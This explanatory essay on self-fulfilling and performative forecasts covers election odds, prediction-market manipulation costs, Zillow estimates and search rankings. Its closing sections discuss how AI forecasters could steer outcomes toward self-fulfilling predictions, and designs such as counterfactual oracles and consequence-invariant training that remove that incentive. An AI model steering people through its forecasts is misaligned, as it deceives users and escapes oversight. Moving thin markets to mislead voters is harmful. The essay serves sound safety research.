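The data can't show which estimate is more accurate. Westwood and colleagues don't claim to have shown that forecasts decided the election, and *Response to FiveThirtyEight’s Podcast about our paper*, a reply to their critics, says that their work can't establish this. The forecasters were trying to be accurate, so any effect was incidental. If forecasts of a Clinton win led complacent supporters to stay at home, the effect was also self-defeating, because it made her win less likely.

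Forecasts may have had more influence through a few officials than through millions of voters. Shortly before the vote, James Comey, then director of the FBI, told Congress that he was reopening an investigation into Clinton's emails. Westwood and colleagues point out that he was certain at the time that she would win. Ordinary polls might have made him just as certain.

### Evidence from real elections

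The largest measured effect on turnout comes from France. Some French overseas territories voted after mainland exit polls had revealed the likely winner, until a reform moved their vote earlier. Rebecca Morton and colleagues used this change as a natural experiment in a 2015 study. According to Westwood and colleagues' summary, turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after the exit polls. Morton and colleagues also found that those who did vote were more likely to choose the expected winner.

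An exit poll reports votes already cast, so it can make further voting look nearly pointless. A forecast published a week earlier leaves more doubt and probably has a smaller effect on turnout. In the United States, television networks have sometimes announced a presidential winner while people on the West Coast were still voting. Westwood and colleagues report that studies of these early calls generally found small but meaningful falls in turnout.

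Experiments with real voters before election day have had mixed results. In one, telephone calls describing a poll that showed a close race raised turnout among the people reached. Postcards with similar messages had no detectable effect, but the researchers couldn't tell whether anyone had read them. Turnout is also generally higher in close elections, but much of that could be because campaigns work harder in them.

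None of these studies shows that a published forecast changed who won an election. There is good evidence that news of a nearly certain result can keep people from voting, and weaker evidence that a published win probability does so. To change the result, this effect would have to reduce one side's turnout more than the other's in a close race, and researchers have not measured that for any particular election.

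### Market odds in the 2026 midterms

In the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, voters saw a newer kind of forecast, based on prices from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi. People on these markets trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. News reports treat a price of 68 cents for a contract on a candidate as a 68% chance of winning.

These odds reached many people who never bet. Yoon's *Will Prediction Markets Affect Democracy?* (2026) lists Kalshi's partnerships with CNN, CNBC and Fox, and Polymarket's with Dow Jones and Substack. Kate Knibbs, a journalist who covers the industry, said in The Intercept's *Prediction Markets Have a Lock on the Midterms* (2026) that the markets had quickly become "another source of truth" about likely events. Lee's *New Study Finds Prediction Markets Are Influencing Voters* (2026) reports on a survey supported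 by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The odds shifted respondents' views of which candidates were electable, though that may not change how they vote.

Forecasts also influence the markets. On the night of the 2018 midterms, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight misread partial results and briefly gave Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives. Westwood and colleagues note that the Republicans' odds on the betting market PredictIt then rose above 50%, and that yields on US government bonds briefly jumped. The timing suggests that at least some traders followed the forecast, though traders could have misread the same partial results on their own.

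### The price of moving a price

Most markets on the midterms were small. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) examined 7,466 markets on congressional races on 10 August, when people had bet $133 million in total. It found that 87% of the markets had attracted less than $10,000. A $100 bet would have moved the price by at least 5 cents in 69% of the small markets that had current orders. Yoon cites a later estimate that $3,500 would have moved 97% of midterm markets by that much.

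The expected loss from such a bet is much smaller than the bet itself. Suppose a candidate has a 40% chance of winning and her contract costs 40 cents. A supporter spends $100 and pushes the price steadily up to 45 cents, paying 42.5 cents on average for about 235 contracts. Each contract is still worth 40 cents on average, so the supporter expects to lose 2.5 cents on each, or about $6 in total. Keeping the price at 45 cents costs more, because other traders can profit by selling at that price.

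Kalshi relies on those traders to correct the odds. Its general counsel, quoted in *Midterm elections shaping up as big business for gamblers* (Levy, 2026), says that in a highly liquid market with strong traders "the pricing will snap back" and the manipulator will lose money. This is plausible for a famous Senate race but less so for a market that few people watch. Levy also quotes a law professor who worries that one large bet can attract others, citing racetrack research by the economist Colin Camerer. In the experiment Camerer published in 1998, however, large temporary bets visibly moved the odds but had almost no net effect on what other people bet.

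A distorted price can affect the news before traders correct it. Bangkokbiznews' *เปิดด้านมืด ‘ตลาดเดิมพัน’ Polymarket* (2026), drawing partly on Bloomberg's reporting, describes a Polymarket user who bet about $44,000 on Matt Mahan, a candidate for governor of California. Mahan's odds rose to 96% while he was polling at about 4%. Other traders gradually brought the price down, but some newspapers had already reported a surge of support for him. The article also says that CNN used a Kalshi market with only $16,000 of trading to discuss the next Speaker of the House, and that a few hundred dollars could move a market of that size by 10 points.

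### Who seeks the effect

A prediction market matches buyers with sellers, and no step in that process selects a price for its effect on voters. A trader who buys because she thinks a contract is underpriced moves the odds only incidentally. A supporter who buys so that television viewers will see higher odds, or a candidate who does so to attract donors, is seeking an effect. Viewers see the same odds whatever the motive, and the trade alone doesn't reveal it either. The person who bet on Mahan may simply have overestimated his chances.

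When no trader can noticeably move the price, traders have little reason to try to influence an election through it for profit. Each trader treats a candidate's chance of winning as given and only looks for errors in the price. Suppose higher odds attract some voters, so that a candidate's chance of winning is 45% plus a quarter of the market price. At a price of 50 cents, her chance is 57.5%, so traders can profit by buying, and the price rises. At 60 cents, her chance is exactly 60% and nobody gains by trading. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that when each trader has little weight in the market, equilibrium prices lie close to fixed points, which are odds that are correct once voters have seen them. If there are several fixed points, the market may settle near any of them.

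A large trader has different incentives. Someone who already holds 10,000 contracts on the candidate gains $100, on average, for each percentage point her chance of winning rises. Pushing the price up by 5 cents might cost only about $6 in a small market, and in this example it would raise her chance by 1.25 points, worth $125 to that trader. The response slope of 0.25 is invented, and the true figure for an election is unknown and may be close to zero. But the assumption that every trader is small was doubtful in these markets. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective found that 1% of Polymarket accounts were responsible for 68% of the money traded on congressional races, and ten accounts for 17%.

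Levy describes another possible route, in which a candidate encourages supporters to bet on her to give them a financial reason to vote. If the bets were large enough, this could work in a local race that a hundred votes might decide. Kalshi bans candidates from trading on their own races, and in August it fined and suspended a congressional candidate in North Carolina for doing so.

### What election officials feared

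Before the midterms, election officials worried that one-sided odds would keep people from voting, the same concern researchers had raised about forecasts in 2016. They also worried about what people would believe when the favourite lost. The Straits Times' *Prediction markets open new front for US election misinformation* (2026) reports that after Spencer Pratt failed to reach the final round of the Los Angeles mayoral election in June, some influencers cited the odds that had favoured him as evidence of fraud. Some of the false posts carried labels showing that a prediction market had paid for them. Kalshi later told its paid partners not to question official results.

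Many favourites would lose even if the odds were perfectly calibrated. If a market correctly gives the favourite a 90% chance in each of 100 races, about ten favourites will lose, and someone who treats 90% as a certainty may find those results suspicious.

Jared DeMarinis, who runs Maryland's elections, banned poll workers from betting on elections. *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (Allyn, 2026) describes growing concern about outside attempts to influence the markets, after a stunt with fake polls that may not have been an attempt to rig the markets. These reports document fears and a few incidents but don't measure whether the odds changed turnout or anyone's vote.

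### Keeping forecasts from voters

Some governments ban the publication of new polls shortly before a vote. The ban covers the last 15 days in Italy, the last five in Spain, and voting day and the day before in France. These bans apply whatever the pollster's motive, so they can reduce incidental effects that a rule against manipulation would miss.

The French overseas reform is the closest thing to a test. It moved the overseas vote ahead of the mainland exit polls, and turnout was much higher when voters had not seen them. This supports withholding exit polls until everyone has voted, as Britain does. It is weaker support for bans on ordinary polls, for which there is little direct evidence. Canada's Supreme Court struck down a three-day ban of this kind in 1998 because it found too little evidence of harm to justify the limit on free expression.

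Bans are also hard to enforce across borders. A newspaper in Andorra has published Spanish polls during Spain's blackout, and parties and investors can still pay for private polls. People can also watch prediction market odds change on their phones after the last legal poll. *More than half of states restrict betting on elections* (Dayak, 2026) reports that most US states have some law against election betting. Those laws restrict who can place a bet, but voters who have never bet can still see the odds on television.

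A polling blackout also prevents pollsters from correcting earlier errors. If the last poll before the ban wrongly put the mayor on 38%, bandwagon voters could still abandon her, and no pollster could legally publish a more accurate figure before the vote.

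## How large incidental effects become when many people use one forecaster

An honest forecaster with few readers can make a mistake without changing much. When most of the people who determine an outcome rely on the same forecast, a mistake in it can change the outcome, and comparing the forecast with the outcome then reveals less of the mistake. The size of this incidental effect depends on how many people the forecast reaches and how strongly they respond.

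### Reach and response

Suppose an AI system forecasts the share of companies in a region that will cut jobs next quarter. Without a forecast, 20% would do so. Companies that see the forecast become 0.8 points more likely to cut jobs for each point it is above 20%, and 0.8 points less likely for each point it is below. The others don't react. If the forecast reaches a share s of the companies, the share that cuts jobs is

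f(p) = 0.2 + 0.8s(p − 0.2).

This is a straight line, f(p) = a + αp. The response slope α is 0.8s, which is the forecast's reach times the average response of those it reaches. The only fixed point is 20%, regardless of the reach.

Now suppose the system publishes 30% by mistake. A forecast e points above the fixed point moves the outcome by αe, so the recorded error is only (1 − α)e.

| | 10% reach | 90% reach |
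|---|---|---|
| Response slope | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| Companies that cut jobs after a forecast of 30% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| Error that shows in the record | 9.2 points | 2.8 points |
| Correct forecast after an energy shock (see below) | 23.3% | 30.7% |

When nine times as many people use a forecaster, the same error does nine times as much damage, and less than a third as much of the error is visible afterwards.

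A forecaster's influence also magnifies changes that have other causes. Suppose a rise in energy prices makes every company 3 points more likely to cut jobs, whatever the forecast. An accurate forecaster raises its figure by 3 points, which leads to more job cuts, so it has to raise the figure again. The total rise is 3 × (1 + α + α² + …) = 3/(1 − α), or 10.7 points at 90% reach. The new forecast is exactly right, but more than two thirds of the rise happened because companies read it.

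In general, an outside change moves the fixed point by 1/(1 − α) times as much as it would if nobody reacted to forecasts. This multiplier is 1.25 for a slope α of 0.2, 2 for a slope of 0.5 and 10 for a slope of 0.9. When the slope is close to 1, small differences in it have a large effect. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the multiplier to 20.

Self-defeating forecasts instead dampen the effect of outside changes. On the road where f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p, the slope is −0.5, so the multiplier is about 0.67. A forecast of 70% instead of the correct 60% lowers the chance of a jam to 55%, so a 10-point error looks like a 15-point one. Wide use can therefore make a traffic forecaster look less accurate than it is, whereas it makes a forecaster of job cuts look more accurate.

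Multiplying reach by response only approximates the slope. If the most responsive people adopt a forecaster first, later users add less to the slope. But the slope is larger if people who never see the forecast react to those who do. For example, a company may lose orders because customers who saw the forecast have become cautious.

### Shared errors

A forecaster may also gain users from its rivals, which leaves the total influence of forecasts unchanged but changes how errors combine. Suppose ten forecasters each serve 9% of the companies, instead of one serving 90%. If each typically misses by 10 points and their errors are independent, the errors partly cancel, and the average forecast typically misses by 10/√10, or about 3.2 points. That error moves the share of companies cutting jobs by about 2.3 points, compared with 7.2 points for a single forecaster that typically misses by 10 points.

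Much of this protection disappears if the forecasters make similar mistakes, as they probably would if they used the same data or the same language model. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the ten forecasters typically move the outcome by 5.3 points. Adding more forecasters of the same kind would not bring this below about 5.1 points.

Independent errors are also easier to find. Each of the ten forecasters moves the outcome by only about 7% of its own error, so about 93% of the error stays visible, compared with 28% for the single forecaster. When the ten disagree, users can also tell that some of them must be wrong.

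Errors can also cancel within one forecaster if it overestimates some things and underestimates others, but not if it has a general bias, such as forecasts that are too pessimistic for every industry. If a million people ask the same model the same question, small variations between its answers may average out, but the error they share remains.

### Performative power

The response slope suits a single public forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner contrast such forecasts, which economists traditionally studied, with systems that make a separate prediction about each person and so change behaviour one person at a time. To measure the influence of these systems, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed the formula

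P = sup over m in M of (1/n) Σ E[d(z(u), z_m(u))].

The sum runs over the n people the system affects. For each person u, z(u) is their current data, such as what they watch or buy, and z_m(u) is what that data would be if the operator switched to model m. d measures the distance between the two, and E averages over chance. M is the set of changes the operator could make, and "sup" (supremum) is the largest average effect among them, or the limit these effects approach.

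In the job-cuts example, let the data be each company's probability of cutting jobs, and suppose the operator could publish any forecast from 10% to 30% instead of 20%. That probability would change by up to 8 points for companies that see the forecast and not at all for the others. Performative power is therefore 0.8 points if 10% of companies see the forecast and 7.2 points if 90% do.

Changes in opposite directions add up in this formula but cancel in the response slope. If a navigation app sends 1,000 drivers from the north road to the south road and another 1,000 the other way, the traffic on each road stays the same, but the app has changed 2,000 journeys. An operator can therefore have great power over individuals while having little effect on the total.

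Because the formula takes the largest effect, the measured effect of any single change gives a lower bound on performative power. An investigator doesn't need to know which market the operator competes in. Hardt and colleagues designed the measure this way partly because competition authorities find it hard to define markets for digital platforms. The investigator also doesn't need to know what the operator wants, since the measure describes what the operator could change, so it covers both sought and incidental influence.

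Hardt and colleagues also studied a theoretical model in which people adapt their behaviour to get a better prediction, as a borrower might to improve a credit score. A monopoly has the most performative power in this model, because people will adapt as long as the effort doesn't exceed the value of the service. Personalized decisions increase this power, while competition and outside options reduce it. Two firms are enough to reduce performative power to zero if their services are perfect substitutes.

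That result probably doesn't apply to public forecasts. A borrower can tell which lender offers better terms, but someone who reads two forecasts usually can't tell which is wrong. In a bank run, a depositor must also consider the forecast that other depositors believe, even if she trusts a different one.

### Why ordinary records do not reveal the slope

Applying this arithmetic to a real forecaster requires estimating the slope, and records of past forecasts and outcomes are usually not enough for that. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) analyses cases in which the outcome equals a direct effect of the facts plus α times the prediction. If the model always gives the same prediction for the same facts, the records contain no cases with the same facts and a different prediction.

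For example, suppose a newspaper rates each bank's weakness x from 0 to 10 and always publishes a 5x% chance of a run. A bank rated 6 gets a forecast of 30%, and 30% of such banks have runs. The forecasts are equally accurate for every other rating. At least three explanations fit these records perfectly:

| Direct effect of weakness | Response slope | Chance of a run at a bank rated 6 if the newspaper published 20% |
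|---|---|---|
| 5x% | 0 | 30% |
| 2.5x% | 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.5x% | 0.9 | 21% |

More records of the same kind would not help choose between them. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that the effect of predictions cannot, in general, be recovered from such data, and describe three conditions under which it can.

One way to measure a forecast's effect on outcomes is to use randomness in the predictions. If the newspaper published 28% for some banks rated 6 and 32% for others, chosen at random, a slope of 0.5 would produce a 2-point difference in the frequency of runs, and a slope of 0.9 a 3.6-point difference. Some systems already add random noise to protect privacy. This method measures the effect of forecasts only within the range that people saw, so small variations around 30% provide little evidence about the effect of a 90% forecast. A lender that sets interest rates from its predictions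 would also have to charge similar borrowers different rates at random, which regulation may prevent.

Predictions that come as labels offer another way to measure a prediction's effect. Suppose a school warns every student whose risk score is above a cut-off. Students just above and just below the cut-off are nearly alike, so a jump in graduation rates at that point is probably due to the warning. Applying the result to students far from the cut-off requires assuming that a warning affects everyone equally.

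The effect of predictions on outcomes can also show up when the prediction model is more complicated than the process it predicts. Suppose the facts, x, affect the outcome linearly, but the model predicts x². If outcomes follow 3x + 0.5x², the x² term must come from the predictions, and each one-unit increase in the prediction raises the outcome by 0.5. This works only if the direct effect of x is linear.

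Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these ideas on US census data with simulated effects of predictions added. An ordinary learning method that received the earlier predictions as an input could predict what would happen under a new model when one of the conditions held, but adding that input made its results worse when none did. Operators therefore need to record which prediction each person saw, as well as the outcome. The method also assumes that a prediction about one person doesn't affect anyone else, so it can't be applied to bank runs.

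### Moving a search result down one place

Researchers can create the missing randomness without the operator's help. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured how far a search engine can redirect people by moving results around, using a browser extension that rearranged the results before the user saw them. A European Commission case against Google depended partly on the size of this effect. In 2017, the Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

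They recruited 85 people, who used Google and Bing as usual from September 2023 to January 2024. For each new search, the extension chose at random whether to leave the page alone, swap two of the top three results, or hide advertisements and shopping boxes, sometimes along with a swap. This took about 40 milliseconds, and early testers gave no sign of noticing the changes. The researchers kept the changes small because the Commission had stopped its own experiment on Bing after a week, when larger changes made the results noticeably worse. The extension recorded 56,971 clicks. The researchers removed each person's first four days and any searches the extension couldn't read reliably, which left 45,625 clicks.

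On Google, the first result received 43% of clicks in its normal place and 24% when it moved down one place, so it lost 44% of its clicks. When it moved down two places, its share fell by 27 percentage points. The second result lost 39% of its clicks when it moved down one place. For pages where Google normally showed a shopping box (only 3.2% of the data), Mendler-Dünner and colleagues estimated that a one-place drop combined with advertisements and boxes reduced the first result's clicks by 66%.

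Google's power over another website is the effect in these figures multiplied by the share of the site's visitors it applies to, just as the response slope is reach times response. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues imagine a shopping site that gets 80% of its visitors from Google, 70% of them while it is one of the top two results. If the average loss in those positions is 53%, Google can redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the site's traffic. The 80% is realistic, since the Commission's figures for European shopping-comparison sites reached 82%.

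A ranking resembles a forecast of which result the user will want. Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average, so each of the orders it tried was close to performatively stable. If a search engine treated clicks as evidence of relevance, they would seem to confirm whichever order it showed. Google's usual order was still informative, because the result Google normally ranked first got more clicks in the top position than the other results did when they were placed there.

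The resemblance is limited because position affects what people notice, whereas a published probability mainly affects what they believe. Clicking also takes little effort and is easy to undo, unlike withdrawing savings, and it hardly depends on what other users click. The researchers recruited the participants personally, so the exact percentages may differ for the public. The effect seemed larger on Bing, but that result is much less certain because only about 600 searches were made there.

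### House-price estimates

Zillow, a US property website, publishes an algorithmic estimate of market value, called a Zestimate, for about 104 million homes. The algorithm relies mainly on the prices of similar homes, which may themselves reflect earlier Zestimates. Homes with high estimates also tend to be valuable for other reasons, so simply comparing estimates with prices can't isolate the estimates' influence on prices.

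Fu, Jin and Liu (2023), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, used updates to Zillow's algorithm to test whether its estimates affect home prices. They followed about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh from March 2019 to March 2021. Zillow updated the algorithm in April, June and October 2019, and most estimates changed abruptly. Buyers and sellers are unlikely to have changed their views of the same features of homes in the same way on the same dates, so if prices followed the new estimates, the estimates were probably the cause.

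A 1% higher estimate led sellers to ask for 0.733% more. When Fu and colleagues looked only at homes listed within about a month of an update, where the comparison is most convincing, the figure was 0.579%. Buyers reacted much less. At a given asking price, a 1% higher estimate raised the sale price by 0.081%, and other versions of the calculation gave 0.05% to 0.18%. For a $500,000 home, an estimate 10% too high would raise the asking price by about $37,000, but would raise the sale price by only about $4,000 if the asking price stayed the same.

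These percentages are averages over everyone in the market, including people who never looked at Zillow, so they already combine reach and response. By the earlier arithmetic, checking the estimate against asking prices would miss about 73% of an error in it, while checking it against sale prices would miss only about 8% if the asking price stayed the same.

In March 2022, Zillow reported that its price estimates had a median error of 1.9% for homes on the market and 6.9% for others. Fu and colleagues found that the estimate moves towards the asking price as soon as a home goes on sale, so the error for homes on the market is smaller partly because of information the seller has just supplied.

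Errors in home price estimates might spread from one home to the next. Fu and colleagues cite a 2020 theoretical model by Nikhil Malik, which showed that this kind of feedback could create a self-fulfilling prophecy. They tested this possibility by simulating 10,000 similar homes with the effects they had measured. When they raised all the estimates by 20% on average, asking and sale prices jumped, then returned to normal after about 60 simulated weeks.

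The error faded because each step reduced it. In the simulation, an estimate that was 1% too high raised the asking price by about 0.73% and the sale price by about 0.11%, and the next estimates were averages of such prices. Errors in the estimates for individual homes also cancelled out in this averaging, so only a market-wide error had a noticeable effect.

However, the simulation assumes that a higher asking price doesn't itself raise the sale price, though it probably does. In the real data, homes with a 1% higher asking price sold for about 0.94% more. Part of that difference must reflect better homes. But if all of it were an effect of the asking price, and asking and sale prices counted equally in the next estimates, about 76% of an error would survive each round of sales, compared with 42% under the simulation's assumptions. After five rounds, about a quarter of the error would remain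 instead of about 1%.

Fu and colleagues also looked for lasting errors after the US government declared a national emergency over COVID-19 in March 2020. They compared later listings in postcodes where homes already on the market had sold for unexpectedly high or low prices relative to their asking prices. From May to August, asking prices were 4–5% higher in the postcodes with unexpectedly high sale prices, but by autumn the gap was too small to detect. This supports the simulation, although the later figures are imprecise. The estimates themselves were still about 4% apart in November and December, which could be due to chance.

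An influential estimate can also help people. *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market* (Fu et al.) finds that Zestimates raise both sellers' profits and buyers' gains on average. A seller who is less uncertain about a home's value can wait for a buyer who really wants it. Zestimates are less accurate in poorer neighbourhoods, but people there benefit more because they start with less information.

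### Giving up a sure dollar

People may also change their behaviour just because they believe an AI system has predicted it. Naito and Shirado tested this in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, using four preregistered studies with 1,305 participants in total. The last study was the experiment in which people repeatedly chose between one box and two.

Box A always contained $1. Box B contained $3 if the system had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The system made its prediction before the participant chose, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking Box B alone. This is a small-stakes version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that philosophers use to study rational choice.

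In the first study, 41% of participants gave up the sure dollar when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26% when a random wheel had filled the box. In the second, the figures were 42–45% for AI and 15.3% for a random device. Chatting with the AI beforehand made no significant difference. Across both studies, AI prediction raised the share who gave up the dollar from roughly 18% to 43%, multiplying the odds by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). Depending on what the AI predicted, the change in behaviour reduced average earnings by 10.7% to 42.9%.

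Someone might take only Box B because they treat their own choice as evidence of what the AI has predicted. If the AI is right with probability q, this reasoning gives an expected $3q for Box B alone and $1 + $3(1 − q) for both boxes, so Box B alone is better only if q is above two thirds. In the second study, participants who faced the AI estimated its accuracy at about 62–63% on average, which is below that threshold. Those who took only Box B also had much the same beliefs about accuracy as those who took both. Naito and Shirado suggest that people also differ in how closely they tie their actual choice to the one they expect to make.

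The third study used everyday situations, such as deciding whether to accept a job interview when another employer might already have rejected candidates it predicted would keep looking. Participants gave up the extra option in 26.7% of cases with an AI prediction, 36.6% with a prediction by human experts and 10.6% with no prediction. Predictions by human experts therefore also produced the effect, and in this study they influenced participants somewhat more than AI predictions did.

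In the final, repeated study, the AI predicted in every round that one half of the participants would take only Box B and that the other half would take both boxes. Its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% over the five rounds. Almost all of the increase came from the group predicted to take both boxes. By the last round, only 30.6% of that group took Box B alone.

There is a simpler explanation for this than the self-fulfilling prophecy Naito and Shirado describe. Box B was always empty in that group, so anyone who took it alone earned nothing and had good reason to switch. Participants' average belief about the AI's accuracy hardly changed over the five rounds, and they were moving towards the choice that most people made when no AI was involved. The study had no group that repeated the task with a random device, so it can't show how much of the change was a response to the prediction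 and how much to the empty box.

No system in these experiments made a real prediction, which makes the effect of belief easier to isolate. A system known to be accurate might have a larger effect. But participants in the first three studies chose before they saw any prediction, so the results don't show how behaviour changes when a published number goes up or down.

### Which estimates apply to AI forecasters

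Zillow's figures are the best guide to AI tools that suggest a number to people who then have to name one themselves, such as a rent, a salary or a price. The figures suggest that the first offer will follow the tool closely, but they don't show that the final result will, because someone else has to agree to it. One website's estimates moved asking prices about nine times as much as they moved what buyers paid at a given asking price. To judge a forecaster's effect, one therefore needs to know which decision its forecasts are used for, as well as how many people use it.

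The search experiment is more relevant to AI assistants that choose which products or sources a user sees first. An assistant that names a single option might have more influence than a list of ten, but the experiment didn't test this. The experiment's percentages don't apply to a forecast such as "a 30% chance of recession", because the order of search results affects people partly by directing their attention. Naito and Shirado's results support the general claim that belief in a prediction can change behaviour, but neither the 3.39 nor the rise in accuracy gives a response slope.

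None of these studies measured the slope for a widely used AI forecaster of public events. *When Predictions Shape Reality*, which reviews 84 works, notes that practitioners have had no simple way to judge how severe the problem is in a particular use, and proposes a framework to help them. To measure the slope, an operator could record every forecast it shows, vary some of them slightly at random and follow the outcomes. A single national event has only one outcome, so the operator would need many similar events.

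Extrapolation is least reliable when people respond to one another, as in bank runs, or when the reactions of two sides partly cancel, as in elections. The effect can then jump as a forecaster gains users. Suppose some depositors follow the bank-run function and the rest ignore the newspaper, so their part of the risk stays at the baseline of 10%. The chance of a run is then an average of the function's value and 10%, weighted by the newspaper's reach. If the newspaper reaches 96% of depositors, 10% is the only fixed point, and a system that starts at 90% and keeps retraining will eventually fall to it. At 97% reach, there are two more fixed points, at about 71% and 79%, and the same system will settle at 79%. These thresholds come from an invented function, but they show why measurements from a forecaster's early years may not predict its effect once almost everyone uses it.

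## Ways to build forecasters that do not seek their effects

Some designs keep a forecaster from seeking its effects by changing what training can reward. Others prevent it from choosing among forecasts that would each prove correct. With any of these designs, a published forecast still influences its readers, so an operator concerned about that influence also needs rules for what to release.

### Scoring only the forecasts nobody reads

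A forecast that nobody sees can't change the outcome. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) uses this fact in a design called a counterfactual oracle. Suppose the newspaper's system forecasts the chance of a run on a bank each week, and a random device determines whether anyone sees the forecast. In most weeks the newspaper publishes it, and the system gets a reward of zero whatever happens. In the few other weeks the software hides the forecast, which the paper calls an erasure, and uses a proper scoring rule to reward the system once the outcome is known.

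The system has to settle on its forecast before the device determines whether to erase it. Forecasts are rewarded only in the weeks when they are erased, and an erased forecast can't start a run because depositors don't read it. The best forecast is therefore the probability of a run given an erasure, which for this bank is the baseline. This holds however rare erasures are, because making them rarer shrinks the expected reward for every forecast in the same proportion.

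This design removes the reward for steering even for a system that maximizes reward, as long as it can't tamper with the automatic scorer and maximizes only its reward for the current question. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) illustrates this with a diagram of two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. The reward depends only on the copy in which the answer goes unread, so the system gains nothing by influencing the other.

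This method requires more data and effort from the operator. If the software hides one forecast in 100, the system needs about 50,000 questions to learn from 500 outcomes. Software must also be able to check the answer to each question during an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work, which produces useful answers only if someone tests the treatment when the answer stays hidden. After an erasure, nobody may put the same question to a second system and read its reply, because the first system's score would then depend on a world that the second system's forecast had influenced.

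*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers are erased only inside the system's planning model. The operator then never has to throw away a real answer, but the forecasts are only as good as the model's predictions of what would happen without them.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested their design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody saw the forecast, each company earned a fixed amount. If the public saw it, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned to predict the fixed amounts almost perfectly, but its published forecasts stayed wrong however long it trained. For a company that would earn 6 without a published forecast, the network predicted 6, and publication raised the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have been correct, but training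 did not reward the network for giving it. The extra 1.8 is incidental influence, which the design does not remove.

### The probability in a world without the forecast

A counterfactual forecast estimates how likely an event would be if nobody read the forecast. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that anyone reading the forecast knows this premise is false, so the answer describes "the wrong world".

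How large a counterfactual forecast's error is after publication depends on the reaction function. If the bank's baseline chance of a run is 20%, the newspaper publishes 20% and the chance becomes 15.8%, an error of about 4 points. On the road where f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p, the counterfactual forecast of a jam is 90%, but the chance after publication is 45%. A commuter who wants to know whether the road will be clear needs the 45% figure.

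A counterfactual forecast is often more useful as a warning, as with the school's estimate of a student's chances without a tutor. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* makes the same point about forecasts of future risks, which people ask for so that they can prevent the harm. The objection is therefore strongest when readers mistake a counterfactual forecast for an ordinary one.

An operator can also skip the erasures and word each question as a supposition, such as "if this answer were deleted unread". Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, include such questions in an earlier version of their plan for a non-agentic forecaster, and point out a technical problem. A conditional probability is the probability of two things together divided by the probability of the condition. If the system's data make it certain that the newspaper prints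 every forecast, the condition has probability zero and the calculation becomes zero divided by zero. Training then can't rule out any answer, so the system is again free to choose among answers, which the question was supposed to prevent.

### Denying the forecaster a model of itself

A forecaster can't plan to influence anyone if its model of the world doesn't include the forecaster itself, so a designer might try to keep information about the system out of that model. As steps toward this, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose that users leave any mention of the AI out of their questions and that the system keep no memory from one question to the next.

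These steps make deliberate steering harder, but a system can reach self-fulfilling forecasts without representing itself. Suppose the newspaper's system has learned only that some forecaster publishes figures about banks that nearly always prove right. It predicts the coming week by drafting a sequence of events and revising whatever it rates as implausible. It gives a low rating to a draft in which that forecaster announces a 30% chance of a run and the chance becomes 24.6%, because the forecaster is rarely wrong. The system changes the announcement to 24.6%, works out how depositors would respond, and revises the figure again. It repeats this until it reaches a fixed point, then publishes the result without ever modelling its own influence.

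The same thing can happen between two systems that each have information about the other but not about themselves. If each revises its forecast after receiving the other's, they may move step by step to a fixed point. An operator could have both forecast on the assumption that people will ignore all such forecasters, but that makes the question counterfactual, with the drawback Heitzig describes.

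Removing the self-model also does not stop retraining or selection after release from favoring self-fulfilling predictions, since neither requires the system to model its readers. A system that truly ignored its effect would be wrong whenever that effect was large, as it can be with traffic forecasts.

### Training that ignores consequences

In 2026, Bengio and colleagues proposed a forecaster whose training must be consequence-invariant, meaning that no update or selection may depend on what happens after people use its predictions. The forecaster is still allowed to have information about itself and its readers.

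The system trains on a dataset that stays fixed throughout training. Each record is either a direct observation, such as a measurement, or a note that a particular person made a particular claim. Recording claims this way lets the system learn from what people write without treating it as true or learning to imitate the writers' goals. The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities an ideal reasoner would reach by updating broad prior beliefs on the dataset. The training penalty is zero only if the system's probabilities match that target, so the system can't lower the penalty by changing the world.

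Bengio and colleagues also require the system to treat its own published predictions as interventions. Suppose that, in old records, a newspaper published 90% mostly for banks with weak finances. A system that treated the published figure as evidence would infer that a bank given 90% was weak. If the system instead treats the figure as an intervention, it predicts what would follow if someone simply set the figure to 90%. This changes its predictions about what happens afterwards, but not its estimate of the bank's finances.

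For the bank-run function, such a predictor would estimate a 24.6% chance of a run if the newspaper published 30%, a 60% chance if it published 60%, and so on. The separate program that chooses what to publish then finds the three fixed points. Its audited rules may use calibration on the fixed data, how closely a figure matches its own consequences, or the predicted probability of harm. All three fixed points match their consequences exactly, so a rule based on that match can't distinguish between them, while a rule that minimizes the predicted chance of a run selects 10%.

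If no figure matches, the program may publish the closest one. On the road where every commuter stays at home after a forecast of 50% or more, the closest figure is 50%, but publishing it makes the chance of a jam 10%. The forecast is then wrong by 40 points, so the operator would do better to publish both estimates with an explanation.

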